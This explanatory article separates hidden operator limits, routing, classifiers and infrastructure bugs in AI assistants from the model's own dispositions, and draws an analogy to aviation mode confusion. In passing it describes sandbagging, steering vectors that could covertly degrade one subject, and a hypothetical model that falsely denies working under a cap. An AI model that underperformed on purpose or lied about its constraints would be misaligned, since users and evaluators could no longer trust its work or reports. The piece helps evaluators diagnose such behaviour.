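# How to tell an AI assistant's hidden operator limits from misbehaviour by the model

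## What can come between a user and the model

An AI assistant is a large language model with a lot of other software around it. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets through training and which are used to predict what comes next in a text. The surrounding software determines which model gets a question, what instructions are added before it, how long the model may work, and whether the user sees the finished answer. A person using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a bank's help window that runs on one of them, sees only the combined output of the model and this software.

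A bad answer can therefore have several causes. When an assistant refuses, stalls or says very little, it may be following a limit the user cannot see, the product may have a fault, or the model may tend to behave that way wherever it runs. Users want to know which, at least to judge whether rephrasing is worth the trouble. Researchers who test models for safety need to know because they can mistake a company's cost setting for a flaw in the model, or the reverse. Two parties control the setup. The provider develops the model and runs it on its servers. The operator deploys an assistant to users and sets its instructions. The operator is often a business that uses a provider's model, but sometimes it is the provider itself.

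For example, a researcher might ask an assistant to put the doses and dates from sixty trial reports into a table. The assistant gets through twenty-six reports, returns a neat partial table with no error message, and says this might be a good point to pause and continue another day.

### Five causes of one halt

The most ordinary possibility is a declared limit. The researcher's plan allows a certain amount of use per week, the provider publishes that amount, and the product warns the user when the allowance runs low. In its October 2026 help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, however, OpenAI commits to showing when an allowance resets only "when that information is available", so a user can reach a declared limit without being told when it resets.

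A hidden limit is a restriction that a provider or operator sets without telling the user that it is affecting the answer. The firm that runs the researcher's assistant pays for every word the model produces, and may have added a line to the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation, usually hidden from the user) asking the model to wind up long jobs. The silent safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a more serious hidden limit. Whether a limit is hidden depends on the person and the moment, though. A company may describe a restriction in a blog post but give no sign of it in the answers it affects, so most of the people affected don't know about it.

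The halt may have been unintended. The harness, the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tools and manages its memory, might have dropped the first page of the conversation, including the request to do all sixty reports. That would be a product fault, which differs from a hidden limit only in that nobody intended it, and a user has no way to observe whether the halt was intended.

A disposition is a tendency of the trained model that persists whether the surrounding product stays the same or is removed. For example, a model may tend to suggest stopping partway through a long job. It could have learned this from messages in which people working on long jobs stop for the night, or the people who rated its answers during training may have preferred short ones. In either case, the model would still suggest stopping when run without the product. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately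 performs below its ability while appearing to try, is also a disposition. A safety researcher might care about something as minor as an unfinished table because it could be a sign of sandbagging.

Cases in which the operator and the model are both at fault are common enough to treat separately. Suppose an assistant stops a job early and, when the researcher asks whether it is working under a limit, says it has none. If the operator's instructions cap the length of a job and tell the model to keep quiet about the cap, the operator is responsible for the halt. Responsibility for the false denial is harder to assign, because the operator asked for silence, but the model could have kept silent without lying ("I can't go into how I'm set up"). The lie is therefore at least partly the model's. A fair account records the halt and the denial as separate findings, with a different party answerable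 for each.

### Refusals trained into the weights

Refusal policies that a provider trains into a model don't fit this scheme well. OpenAI tells users on the same help page that GPT-5.6 has protections trained into the model, along with real-time checks and monitoring, and that these safeguards sometimes catch legitimate requests. A biologist whose harmless question is refused could have triggered either the trained protections or the real-time checks.

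A trained refusal can be classed as a disposition of the model because it is part of the weights, and so is present in every product whatever system prompt an operator writes. It can also be classed as a limit, because the company chose a policy and trained the model to follow it. On this second view, calling the refusal misbehaviour blames the model for working as designed. One objection is that training is imprecise, so the model may also refuse requests the policy never covered, without anyone having decided that it should.

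Providers make the model's own behaviour even harder to distinguish from outside limits when they enforce the same rule through both training and the surrounding system. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company trained that model to avoid romantic roleplay with users it believes to be under 18, then reinforced the training with system-level protections. Much of the behaviour would presumably remain without those protections.

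The most workable convention is to classify a behaviour by whether it comes from the model or from the product around it, and to record separately whether the provider intended it. A trained refusal then counts as a disposition of the model, with a note on whether it matches a policy the provider has published. This keeps the test simple, because an evaluator can check whether the behaviour persists when the same model is used in a different product. It also avoids classing a model's obedience as misbehaviour.

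### Input classifiers

Serving conditions are everything besides the user's message that shapes an answer. This section describes them in roughly the order a request reaches them, though few products have them all and providers rarely publish the exact arrangement.

Often a safety classifier, a separate program that is frequently a smaller model, checks the request first. It scores the request for signs of dangers such as weapons work or self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks or diverts the request, and the main model may never receive it. The user gets a stock refusal, often quickly and with no reference to the details of the question, and naturally concludes that the model is overcautious.

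The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relays complaints from users on Google's forums that an update around 26 August 2026 made the Gemini app refuse harmless fiction, and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a plain notation for formatting text. One user said the app had flagged the Markdown question as a security risk. The users thought a filter was reacting to isolated words. The evidence is thin, consisting of forum posts relayed by an anonymous blog and a fall in the app's store rating from 4.66 to 3.86 in the reviews that followed. The blog also cites a tester's report, but it is dated 9 August, before the update shipped, so it cannot show what the update did. In its release notes, Google mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", so it may have changed the model rather than a filter, and to users the two would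 look much the same.

Some systems sort accounts rather than individual messages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in January 2026 the company began to predict which accounts belong to people under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the hours when its owner is active. It acknowledged that the system would sometimes place adults under the teenage rules by mistake. These adults would find the assistant unusually restrictive on certain subjects in every conversation, and could mistake this for the model's own disposition. In this case, users can check in the settings whether the safeguards apply, and can have them lifted by submitting a selfie.

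### Routing, and OpenAI's two routers

Routing determines which model answers. Fallback is routing to a second model after a classifier blocks the first or a usage allowance runs out. The user sees a sudden change in skill, speed or manner under the same product name, as if the model had become lazy, cold or uninterested.

Routing became widely known in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with a single entry. In the system card, the technical document released with GPT-5, OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picked between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and stated intent, such as a user typing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on live signals, including when users switched models by hand. Once a user reached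 a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. The same question could therefore reach different models on different days, even if the user changed nothing.

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that systems of several models had existed since about 2018 and that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4 had also used one.

GPT-5's autoswitcher broke almost at once. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it had been down for much of the previous day, so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) preserved the post on his weblog. Anyone who published a low opinion of GPT-5 after testing it that day was judging it with a failed router. Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Within days, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users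 could choose modes manually and the older GPT-4o was back. The button for regenerating an answer also showed which model had written it.

The second router had a different purpose. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

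In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies came in a different voice. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user who writes as lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September and cites telemetry that pointed to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. In a statement also reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered the switch, that it applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that the switch was therefore obvious only to people who asked.

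This limit was hidden from the person in the conversation, because nothing on the answer showed that a different model had written it. It was not a complete secret, since OpenAI had announced something like it nearly four weeks earlier, but the announcement was about acute distress and the test covered a good deal more. A user who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth and got a careful paragraph in reply to a sad message would reasonably have thought that GPT-4o had turned on them, when it had not written the reply.

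From 3 October, OpenAI routed conversations showing distress to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, when the user had selected automatic mode or any non-reasoning model. By its own account, it had trained Instant to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. Part of what a switch outside the model had done was now trained into Instant, but a switch still routed users to it. This is an example of the boundary problem described on the previous pages.

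OpenAI has since mostly removed the first router, which switched models according to difficulty. On 11 December 2025 it ended automatic switching to reasoning for users of the Free and Go plans, saying it wanted to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by WIRED, said that hundreds of millions of people would now get the fastest and cheapest model by default. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers one model for both quick and slow answers, with a slider for the amount of thought, and on 14 September it ended automatic switching on those plans too. It said ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

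Typing "think harder" does not move a Plus or Pro user to a higher level of thinking, although in 2025 the router treated a similar phrase as a cue. Business workspaces still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically. The help page repeated the remark about safety switching in October 2026. OpenAI removed the paragraph containing it later that month, but the removal is not evidence that the switching stopped.

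Even when a company admits to routing in general, it can be hard to tell whether a particular request was rerouted. When Instant could still switch automatically to GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI warned that the usual display of the model's thinking might not appear if the reasoning was brief. In *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users complained that the product was overriding their choice of a thinking model. One of them could not decide whether this was a new feature or "some silent quota". Operators can also reroute requests. OpenAI lets administrators of some company workspaces redirect automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini, which uses no credits. An employee there might blame OpenAI or the model for their administrator's decision.

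Routing does not have to cause this confusion, even when it is as automatic as OpenAI's. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a coding assistant that picks a model based on the complexity of the task and the state of the servers, and shows which one it picked when the user hovers over the answer.

### Instructions, effort and memory

The chosen model next receives the system prompt. An operator can use it to set a tone, forbid topics, demand short answers or promote its own products, and the model follows these instructions throughout the conversation. The user sees a steady slant or a subject that the assistant keeps avoiding, which looks like bias or evasiveness, and sometimes like a change of personality. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in what it labelled a system prompt update. Someone comparing transcripts from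 before and after could have mistaken the change for a new model. Users' own settings also take effect at this stage. Since November 2025 a change to ChatGPT's personality or custom instructions has applied immediately to existing conversations, so the tone of an old thread can shift partway through because of a setting the user changed and forgot.

Reasoning effort governs how much a model thinks before and while it answers. At a lower setting, the model answers sooner but checks less and misses steps it would have caught with more time, which looks like carelessness or a loss of ability. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update lowered the Extended setting by accident. OpenAI cut Standard slightly again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. For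 twenty-five days, users could therefore have complained of the same shallow answers from the same model, whether the cause was a deliberate limit or a fault. A similar dispute arose that spring over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

A model has no memory of a conversation between turns, so the harness sends it the earlier text again each time. That text has to fit in the context window, which providers measure in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. When the conversation outgrows the window, the harness trims the context by cutting the oldest part or replacing it with a summary. The assistant can then forget an instruction, ask for a file it already had, or deny agreeing to something it agreed to an hour before, which a frustrated user can mistake for lying. Window size also depends on the mode. OpenAI has listed 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant and 196,000 for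 GPT-5.5 Thinking on company accounts, so changing modes can also change how much of a long conversation the model receives.

### The end of the answer

An output-length cap limits how many tokens a model can produce in one go. Sometimes the cap cuts the text off mid-sentence, and few people mistake that for anything else. But some harnesses tell the model how much room remains, so it can finish within the limit by shortening a table, saying that the rest would follow the same pattern, or offering to continue later. People mistake this second kind of response for laziness, and it fits the researcher's sixty reports fairly well.

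Output classifiers score the model's text during or after writing. If a score crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off, withdraws it or replaces it with a notice. Users sometimes see half a reply appear and vanish, which can look like the model's own decision. Agents, meaning assistants that carry out long tasks with tools, can be stopped the same way. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that a safety monitor would look for cases where an agent might have misread its instructions, and might pause or end the conversation so that the user could review it. A pause that comes with that explanation is a declared limit, but without the explanation it looks as though the assistant has given up. Developers who call a model directly may find a refusal marked in a field of the response, which ordinary users of an app never see.

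Load and rate limits can affect all of this. A busy service may queue requests, return errors or time out. Once a user has spent an allowance, the product may refuse further messages or switch to a weaker model, and the switch is much harder to notice. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not list it in the menu, so those subscribers could not have selected it themselves. On the $200 plan, OpenAI now automatically moves users who exhaust their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. A decline in quality that starts after heavy use and lifts on a schedule points to a quota, but without a record of the timing, it can look as if the model itself gets worse with use.

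### Weakening a model without replacing it

Two techniques let a provider change what a model does while leaving its main weights alone.

The first is the steering vector. As a model processes text, each of its internal layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*, which encodes what the model has computed so far. Researchers can look for a direction *v* among those numbers that is associated with a trait, commonly by averaging *h* over texts that show the trait and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. The provider then replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs. A positive α pushes the output towards the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and a very large α in either direction tends to produce nonsense. If *v* is associated with competence at a dangerous task, a modest negative α could make the model get that task wrong while still writing as fluently as before.

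A developer can change a model's behaviour by training a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a model consists of large grids of weights. The developer leaves a grid *W* frozen, trains two thin grids *B* and *A*, and has the model compute with *W* + *BA* instead. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a shared inner dimension of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. Such a small adapter takes little storage and is easy to attach for some requests and leave off for others, perhaps based on a classifier's output.

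Under either treatment, the user gets plausible but slightly worse answers, possibly on only one subject, with no stock refusal and no change of name or style. Sandbagging looks much the same, and no other layer resembles it so closely. These techniques are also hard to classify under the sorting rule because they act inside the model. They still count as serving conditions because the provider can switch them off and restore the original behaviour, but users and outside testers generally can't.

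| Layer | What the user sees | What it can pass for |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Quick stock refusal that ignores the details of the request | An overcautious model |
| Routing and fallback | Sudden change in skill, speed or tone under the same name | A lazy or moody model |
| System prompt | Steady slant, avoided topics, unusual brevity | Bias, evasiveness, a new personality |
| Reasoning effort | Fast, shallow answers with missed steps | Carelessness, lost ability |
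| Context trimming | Forgotten instructions, contradictions late in a long conversation | Inattention, dishonesty |
| Output-length cap | Text cut off, or a tidy early finish | Laziness, reluctance to finish |
| Output classifier | Text that vanishes, a task that pauses | A model that changes its mind or gives up |
| Load and rate limits | Errors, delays, weaker answers after heavy use | A model that tires or declines over time |
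| Steering vector or add-on | Fluent answers that are worse on some subjects | Sandbagging |

### Anthropic's three bugs

Faults can arise in any of these layers, or below them, in the system that converts the model's numerical output into words. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a static file, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same copy, and that the company could see no way for drift to occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). His argument is sound for the model's weights, but sixteen months later Claude's answers got worse for reasons unrelated to the weights.

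Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes Claude's performance problems to three separate bugs. In one of them, the company's routing began on 5 August 2025 to send about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a million-token context window. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Around 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share of users affected is higher than the share of requests partly because a heavy user sends many requests, any of which could be misrouted.

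A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips introduced a second bug on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and errors appeared in computer code. A code change exposed the remaining bug at about the same time. At each step, Claude computes a probability for every possible next token and chooses among the most likely. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens also sometimes returned badly wrong results. Occasionally, the best token was excluded. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem the previous December, which hid the deeper fault until they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

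Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly lowering quality to save money. The company denied this in the postmortem and, earlier, in its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), where it wrote that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand. Outsiders can't audit that statement, but the symptoms support it. Stray Thai characters in answers don't save money, and it is hard to see what a provider would gain by sending ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones. The users were right that the answers had got worse, but wrong about the cause.

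Anthropic itself was slow to find the right explanation. Its benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but no one at first connected them with the load change made that day. The reports also contradicted each other, because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. A developer on Vertex who tried to reproduce a Claude Code user's complaint would have found nothing and might well have decided that the user was imagining it.

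Retrying didn't help much either. Once a request had been misrouted, follow-ups tended to go to the same wrong server, so a user who tested their suspicion by asking again got the same poor work and could conclude that the model was always like that. With the precision bug, by contrast, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

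## What research on pilots and drivers shows about mode confusion

Airline pilots had this trouble by the late 1980s. Airliners by then carried automation that could change how it flew the aircraft without an order from the crew, and crews sometimes misunderstood what it was doing. Each state of an automated system that has its own rules for what the controls do is called a mode. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term mode confusion when a person is mistaken about which mode the system is in and so is surprised by its behaviour.

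### From mode error to automation surprise

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described the simplest case, mode error, in which someone does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. In some text editors, the D key types a letter in one mode and deletes text in another, so a typist who forgets the mode can accidentally delete a line. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats mode error as a breakdown between person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

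A text editor changes mode only when the typist does something. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in an essay in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that Norman's idea needed extending to machines that also change mode by themselves. They published the essay in 1995 as "How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?". An airliner's flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, switches mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot can therefore go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods said pilots now needed "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

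One example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which would ordinarily have changed only the target. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the same action also switched the autopilot to "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle. The crew worked out what had happened ten seconds before impact.

The moment when a crew notices that it has misunderstood the automation is called an automation surprise, a term that Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) used as the title of a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises*. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew past the point where it should have started descending, and seldom from the displays. The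 risk was greatest when the system acted without an immediate instruction, the user's understanding of it had gaps, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing.

### What the pilots knew

The NASA report by Sarter and Woods contains three studies, all using the Boeing 737-300. The first was a survey, prompted by Earl Wiener's finding in the 1980s that about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation. Around 20 per cent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods sent questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual incidents. They got 135 replies, about 15 per cent, with ratings similar to Wiener's. Pilots who had an incident to describe were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprises occur than of how often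 they occur.

Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the aircraft had been climbing or descending at a rate the pilot had set, and the system abandoned that rate because the airspeed was leaving its permitted range. Another 54 concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was running three slightly different software versions at the time, and an entry in the right format for one could be wrong for another. The only explanation on the screen was "Invalid Entry", which pilots said did not help them find the right format. Users of AI assistants face a similar difficulty when they try to reword a question after a stock refusal.

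Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews training for the aircraft. The crews learned the basic operations quickly, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how the parts of the system affected one another.

For the simulator study they recruited twenty pilots, fourteen with airline experience on the 737-300 and six about to finish their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, built around situations that had proved troublesome in the earlier studies. Before takeoff, they asked each pilot how he or she would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake, without disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would have pushed the throttles forward again. The other four gave the right answer at once, though one of them did so only because he believed it was standard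 procedure.

Leaving the automatic approach mode was hardly easier. There were three ways to do it, and three pilots could name them all, while seven could name none. Later in the approach, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down its glide path. The marks for that signal disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely, but it suggests that people are bad at noticing when an indication disappears. On many assistants, that is the only sign that the mode has changed.

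The sample was small and the situations were deliberately awkward, so the failure rates do not carry over to ordinary flights. The more durable finding may be that pilots were unaware of the gaps in their own knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had behaved unexpectedly. Between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the event. How well pilots understand their automation therefore depends heavily on which behaviour they are asked to explain, even though they use the equipment for a living.

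### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in cloud and darkness, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The account below comes from the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew had planned one approach, learned that it would mean a delay, and changed to another. The captain, who had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, worked out that the new approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A controller offered to guide the aircraft by radar and gave the crew compass headings to fly.

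One knob on the autopilot's control panel set the descent, as an angle in one mode and as a vertical speed in feet per minute in the other. A single button changed both the descent mode and the sideways steering, pairing vertical speed with heading and descent angle with ground track. The airline's procedure was to switch to track and angle before the final turn. The investigators thought the captain might have put this off because heading mode made the controller's instructions easier to follow. If so, the delay would also have left the autopilot in vertical-speed mode.

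At 18:19:39, a little over 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon, the aircraft began its descent, settling at 3,300 feet per minute when the proper rate was about 800. The panel showed a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "33", which looks much like "3.3", a descent angle. Both pilots were busy with the turn, which had been too tight and had left them off the approach line. The vertical-speed reading turned amber. Thirty seconds into the descent, the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and put out the airbrakes, which controlled the speed without correcting the cause. Twelve seconds later he said they would have to watch that it didn't descend, but the co-pilot was talking about the approach line, and the captain seems to have turned his attention back to that. At 18:20:36 an automatic voice announced two hundred feet. The aircraft struck the trees a second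 later, 58 seconds after starting its descent, with the autopilot still following its settings.

The flight recorders did not establish what the crew had done, and the investigators kept three possible explanations. They considered two quite probable. The captain may have believed he was in angle mode, having forgotten to switch or pressed a neighbouring button, or he may have meant to stay in vertical-speed mode and dialled "33" mechanically because he remembered that figure from the briefing. They considered it not very probable that a faulty control panel had passed on a different value from the one he set. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Airbus A320-111*, also treats the mode mix-up as likely but not conclusively established.

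All three explanations would have produced the same descent, so the investigators had to weigh them by other means, including how common each one was. Incident reports suggested that mode mistakes like this went unnoticed for some time roughly once in 100,000 flying hours. The panel fault had occurred at the same airline eight months after the crash, but its estimated rate was about once in a million hours, a tenfold difference before considering anything else about the flight. Someone trying to explain a strange answer from an assistant has the same kind of problem but far less information, because nobody publishes how often each possible cause occurs.

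### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The crew were flying a visual approach and were too high. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* reproduces the board's summary of what came next. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode he expected to speed up the descent. That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have selected, which was above them, so the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which changed the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls airspeed. He then pitched the nose down. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change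 to HOLD.

The aircraft came down through the correct glide path at about 500 feet, sinking at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. The NTSB's slides show that the crew came close to undoing the problem by accident. Each pilot had a switch for the guidance bars on his display. With the autopilot off, turning both switches off together would have made the autothrottle control speed again. The flying pilot's switch was off, but the other pilot's was on, and the two were never off at the same time. Some crews informally switched both off and on again on other kinds of approach, but the 777 manuals did not mention this habit. The monitoring pilot called out the speed at 90 feet, when it had fallen to 110 knots, and added full power too late.

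The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, including the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and poor monitoring of airspeed. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which made mode error more likely. GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports that Asiana had gone further, arguing that the pilots reasonably believed the throttle would protect their speed and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. One can accept the board's finding and still think Asiana had a point. The pilots should have watched their airspeed regardless, but their belief about the autothrottle explains why three of them didn't.

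### Drivers

Drivers now face a milder form of the same problem. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead and lane centring steers, but lane centring can stop while cruise control keeps working. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, showed eighty volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz with both systems. Half of them first had a short lesson on the dashboard icons. Most people in both groups could tell when the car had adjusted its speed, but most of those without the lesson struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. The lesson helped, but even people who had taken it often could not say why lane centring had stopped. Drivers may do worse on the road, because driving is harder than watching a video.

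The institute also surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five such systems. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or less for each of the other names. None of the systems was designed to drive without supervision. People apparently judged the machine's state from its name, and most chat products give users little else to go on.

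### When confusion is possible

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, or failing to predict what comes next. Asaf Degani, Nancy Leveson and John Rushby, working separately and with various colleagues, turned ideas like these into checks that engineers could run on a design before anyone flew it. Their methods differ but share an idea that can be stated as a simple condition.

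Suppose a system can be in various states. Write *d*(*s*) for what the user sees when the system is in state *s*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) for how the system responds in that state to an input *a*. Mode confusion is possible if there are two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ and some input *a* such that

*d*(*s*₁) = *d*(*s*₂), but *r*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *r*(*s*₂, *a*).

In plain terms, two states look the same but respond differently to the same input. For example, the researcher from the previous section, who wanted sixty trial reports put into a table, might be using an assistant with two states, full and limited. In the limited state, a cap stops long jobs early. The account moves from full to limited when its weekly use passes a threshold, and nothing on the screen changes.

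| State | Name on screen | Reply to a short question | Reply to the sixty-report job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Assistant | Correct answer | Sixty rows |
| Limited | Assistant | Correct answer | Twenty-six rows and a polite stop |

The assistant answers short questions the same way in both states, so the researcher could use it all morning without learning that anything had changed. The long job gives different results in each state, but only someone who knows that there are two states can recognise the cause. The researcher assumes there is only one, so when the job produces sixty rows on Monday and twenty-six on Tuesday, the researcher concludes that the difference must come from the wording of the request or from the model. A second attempt on Tuesday also produces twenty-six rows, which seems to confirm that the model has become lazy.

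Memory can sometimes make up for a poor display. If the researcher had switched to the limited state by hand, they could remember doing so, even with the same name on the screen. Memory doesn't help when the switch is automatic, because everything they saw and did could have been the same in either state. So Sarter and Woods were right to treat automation that changes modes by itself as a new problem.

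The provider can remove this condition by showing a different label in each state or by making both states respond alike. Even a secret limit can avoid causing mode confusion if it never varies. If the cap applied to everybody all the time, the researcher might dislike it but would not doubt which mode the assistant was in.

Rushby described both the machine and the user's understanding of it as sets of states, then had a program search every combination of the two for mismatches. He applied this method to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, and the program found a way for the aircraft to climb past its assigned altitude that had already surprised crews in a simulator. Leveson and colleagues listed design features that make confusion more likely, including indirect mode changes and inconsistent behaviour. These methods need a full description of the machine. The makers of an assistant could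 write one for the routing and caps around the model, but hardly for the model itself.

The condition can also miss real confusions if *d*(*s*) means everything on the display. At Strasbourg, the panel distinguished the two modes with a label and a decimal point. *d*(*s*) should therefore include only what a busy person takes in at a glance.

### Remedies and how well they worked

After the Strasbourg crash, the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* asked for the panel to express the descent in unambiguous units and for the target value to appear on the pilots' main display as well. The investigators thought the existing design inherently made mix-ups more likely. The changes address the exact fault and seem sensible, but the recommendations are based on an accident analysis rather than a trial.

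Experiments suggest that a mode signal's effectiveness depends on which sense it reaches. In 1992 Abigail Sellen and colleagues compared ways of telling people which mode a text editor was in. Holding down a foot pedal to stay in a mode prevented more errors than a change on the screen did, presumably because people can't easily forget what their own foot is doing. In a 1999 flight simulation, Aaron Sklar and Sarter used a vibration against the skin to tell participants when the automation changed mode without a command. Participants noticed more of the changes, and reacted faster, than they did with the visual signal alone. This is probably the field's most encouraging result for designers of AI assistants, although people would soon turn off notifications if their phone buzzed at every change of model.

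Experience and training helped less consistently. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, five of the six new pilots at least once entered a target and forgot to activate the mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But experience made a major difference on only three of the tasks in the flight, and many experienced pilots failed the takeoff question. Sarter and Woods attributed this to how rarely the difficult situations arise, which means a pilot can work for years with a few familiar modes and never discover what they don't know. They also discussed, but did not test, displays showing the history of the automation's actions and a rule that the automation should get consent before changing anything. They worried that constant requests for consent would add to the workload that automation was supposed to reduce.

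In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still called automation surprises a significant safety concern. He described a field divided between researchers who look for the error in an individual's thinking and those who look at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Sarter and Woods (2000) wrote in the abstract of a simulator study, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, that a lack of mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem".

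### How far the analogy goes

ChatGPT's safety router of September 2025 closely fits the three conditions that Woods and Sarter gave for automation surprise. People who thought GPT-4o had turned cold were in much the same position as a crew who wrongly believe the autothrottle is controlling their speed. However, none of the studies described above involved a language model, so the case for applying their findings to one rests on a structural similarity that is only partial.

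The most obvious difference between cockpits and AI assistants is that cockpits have mode displays. Investigators of the Strasbourg and San Francisco crashes asked why trained people had missed an indication in front of them. An assistant often gives its user no such indication, and in those cases better attention and training, which help pilots at least a little, can't help the user.

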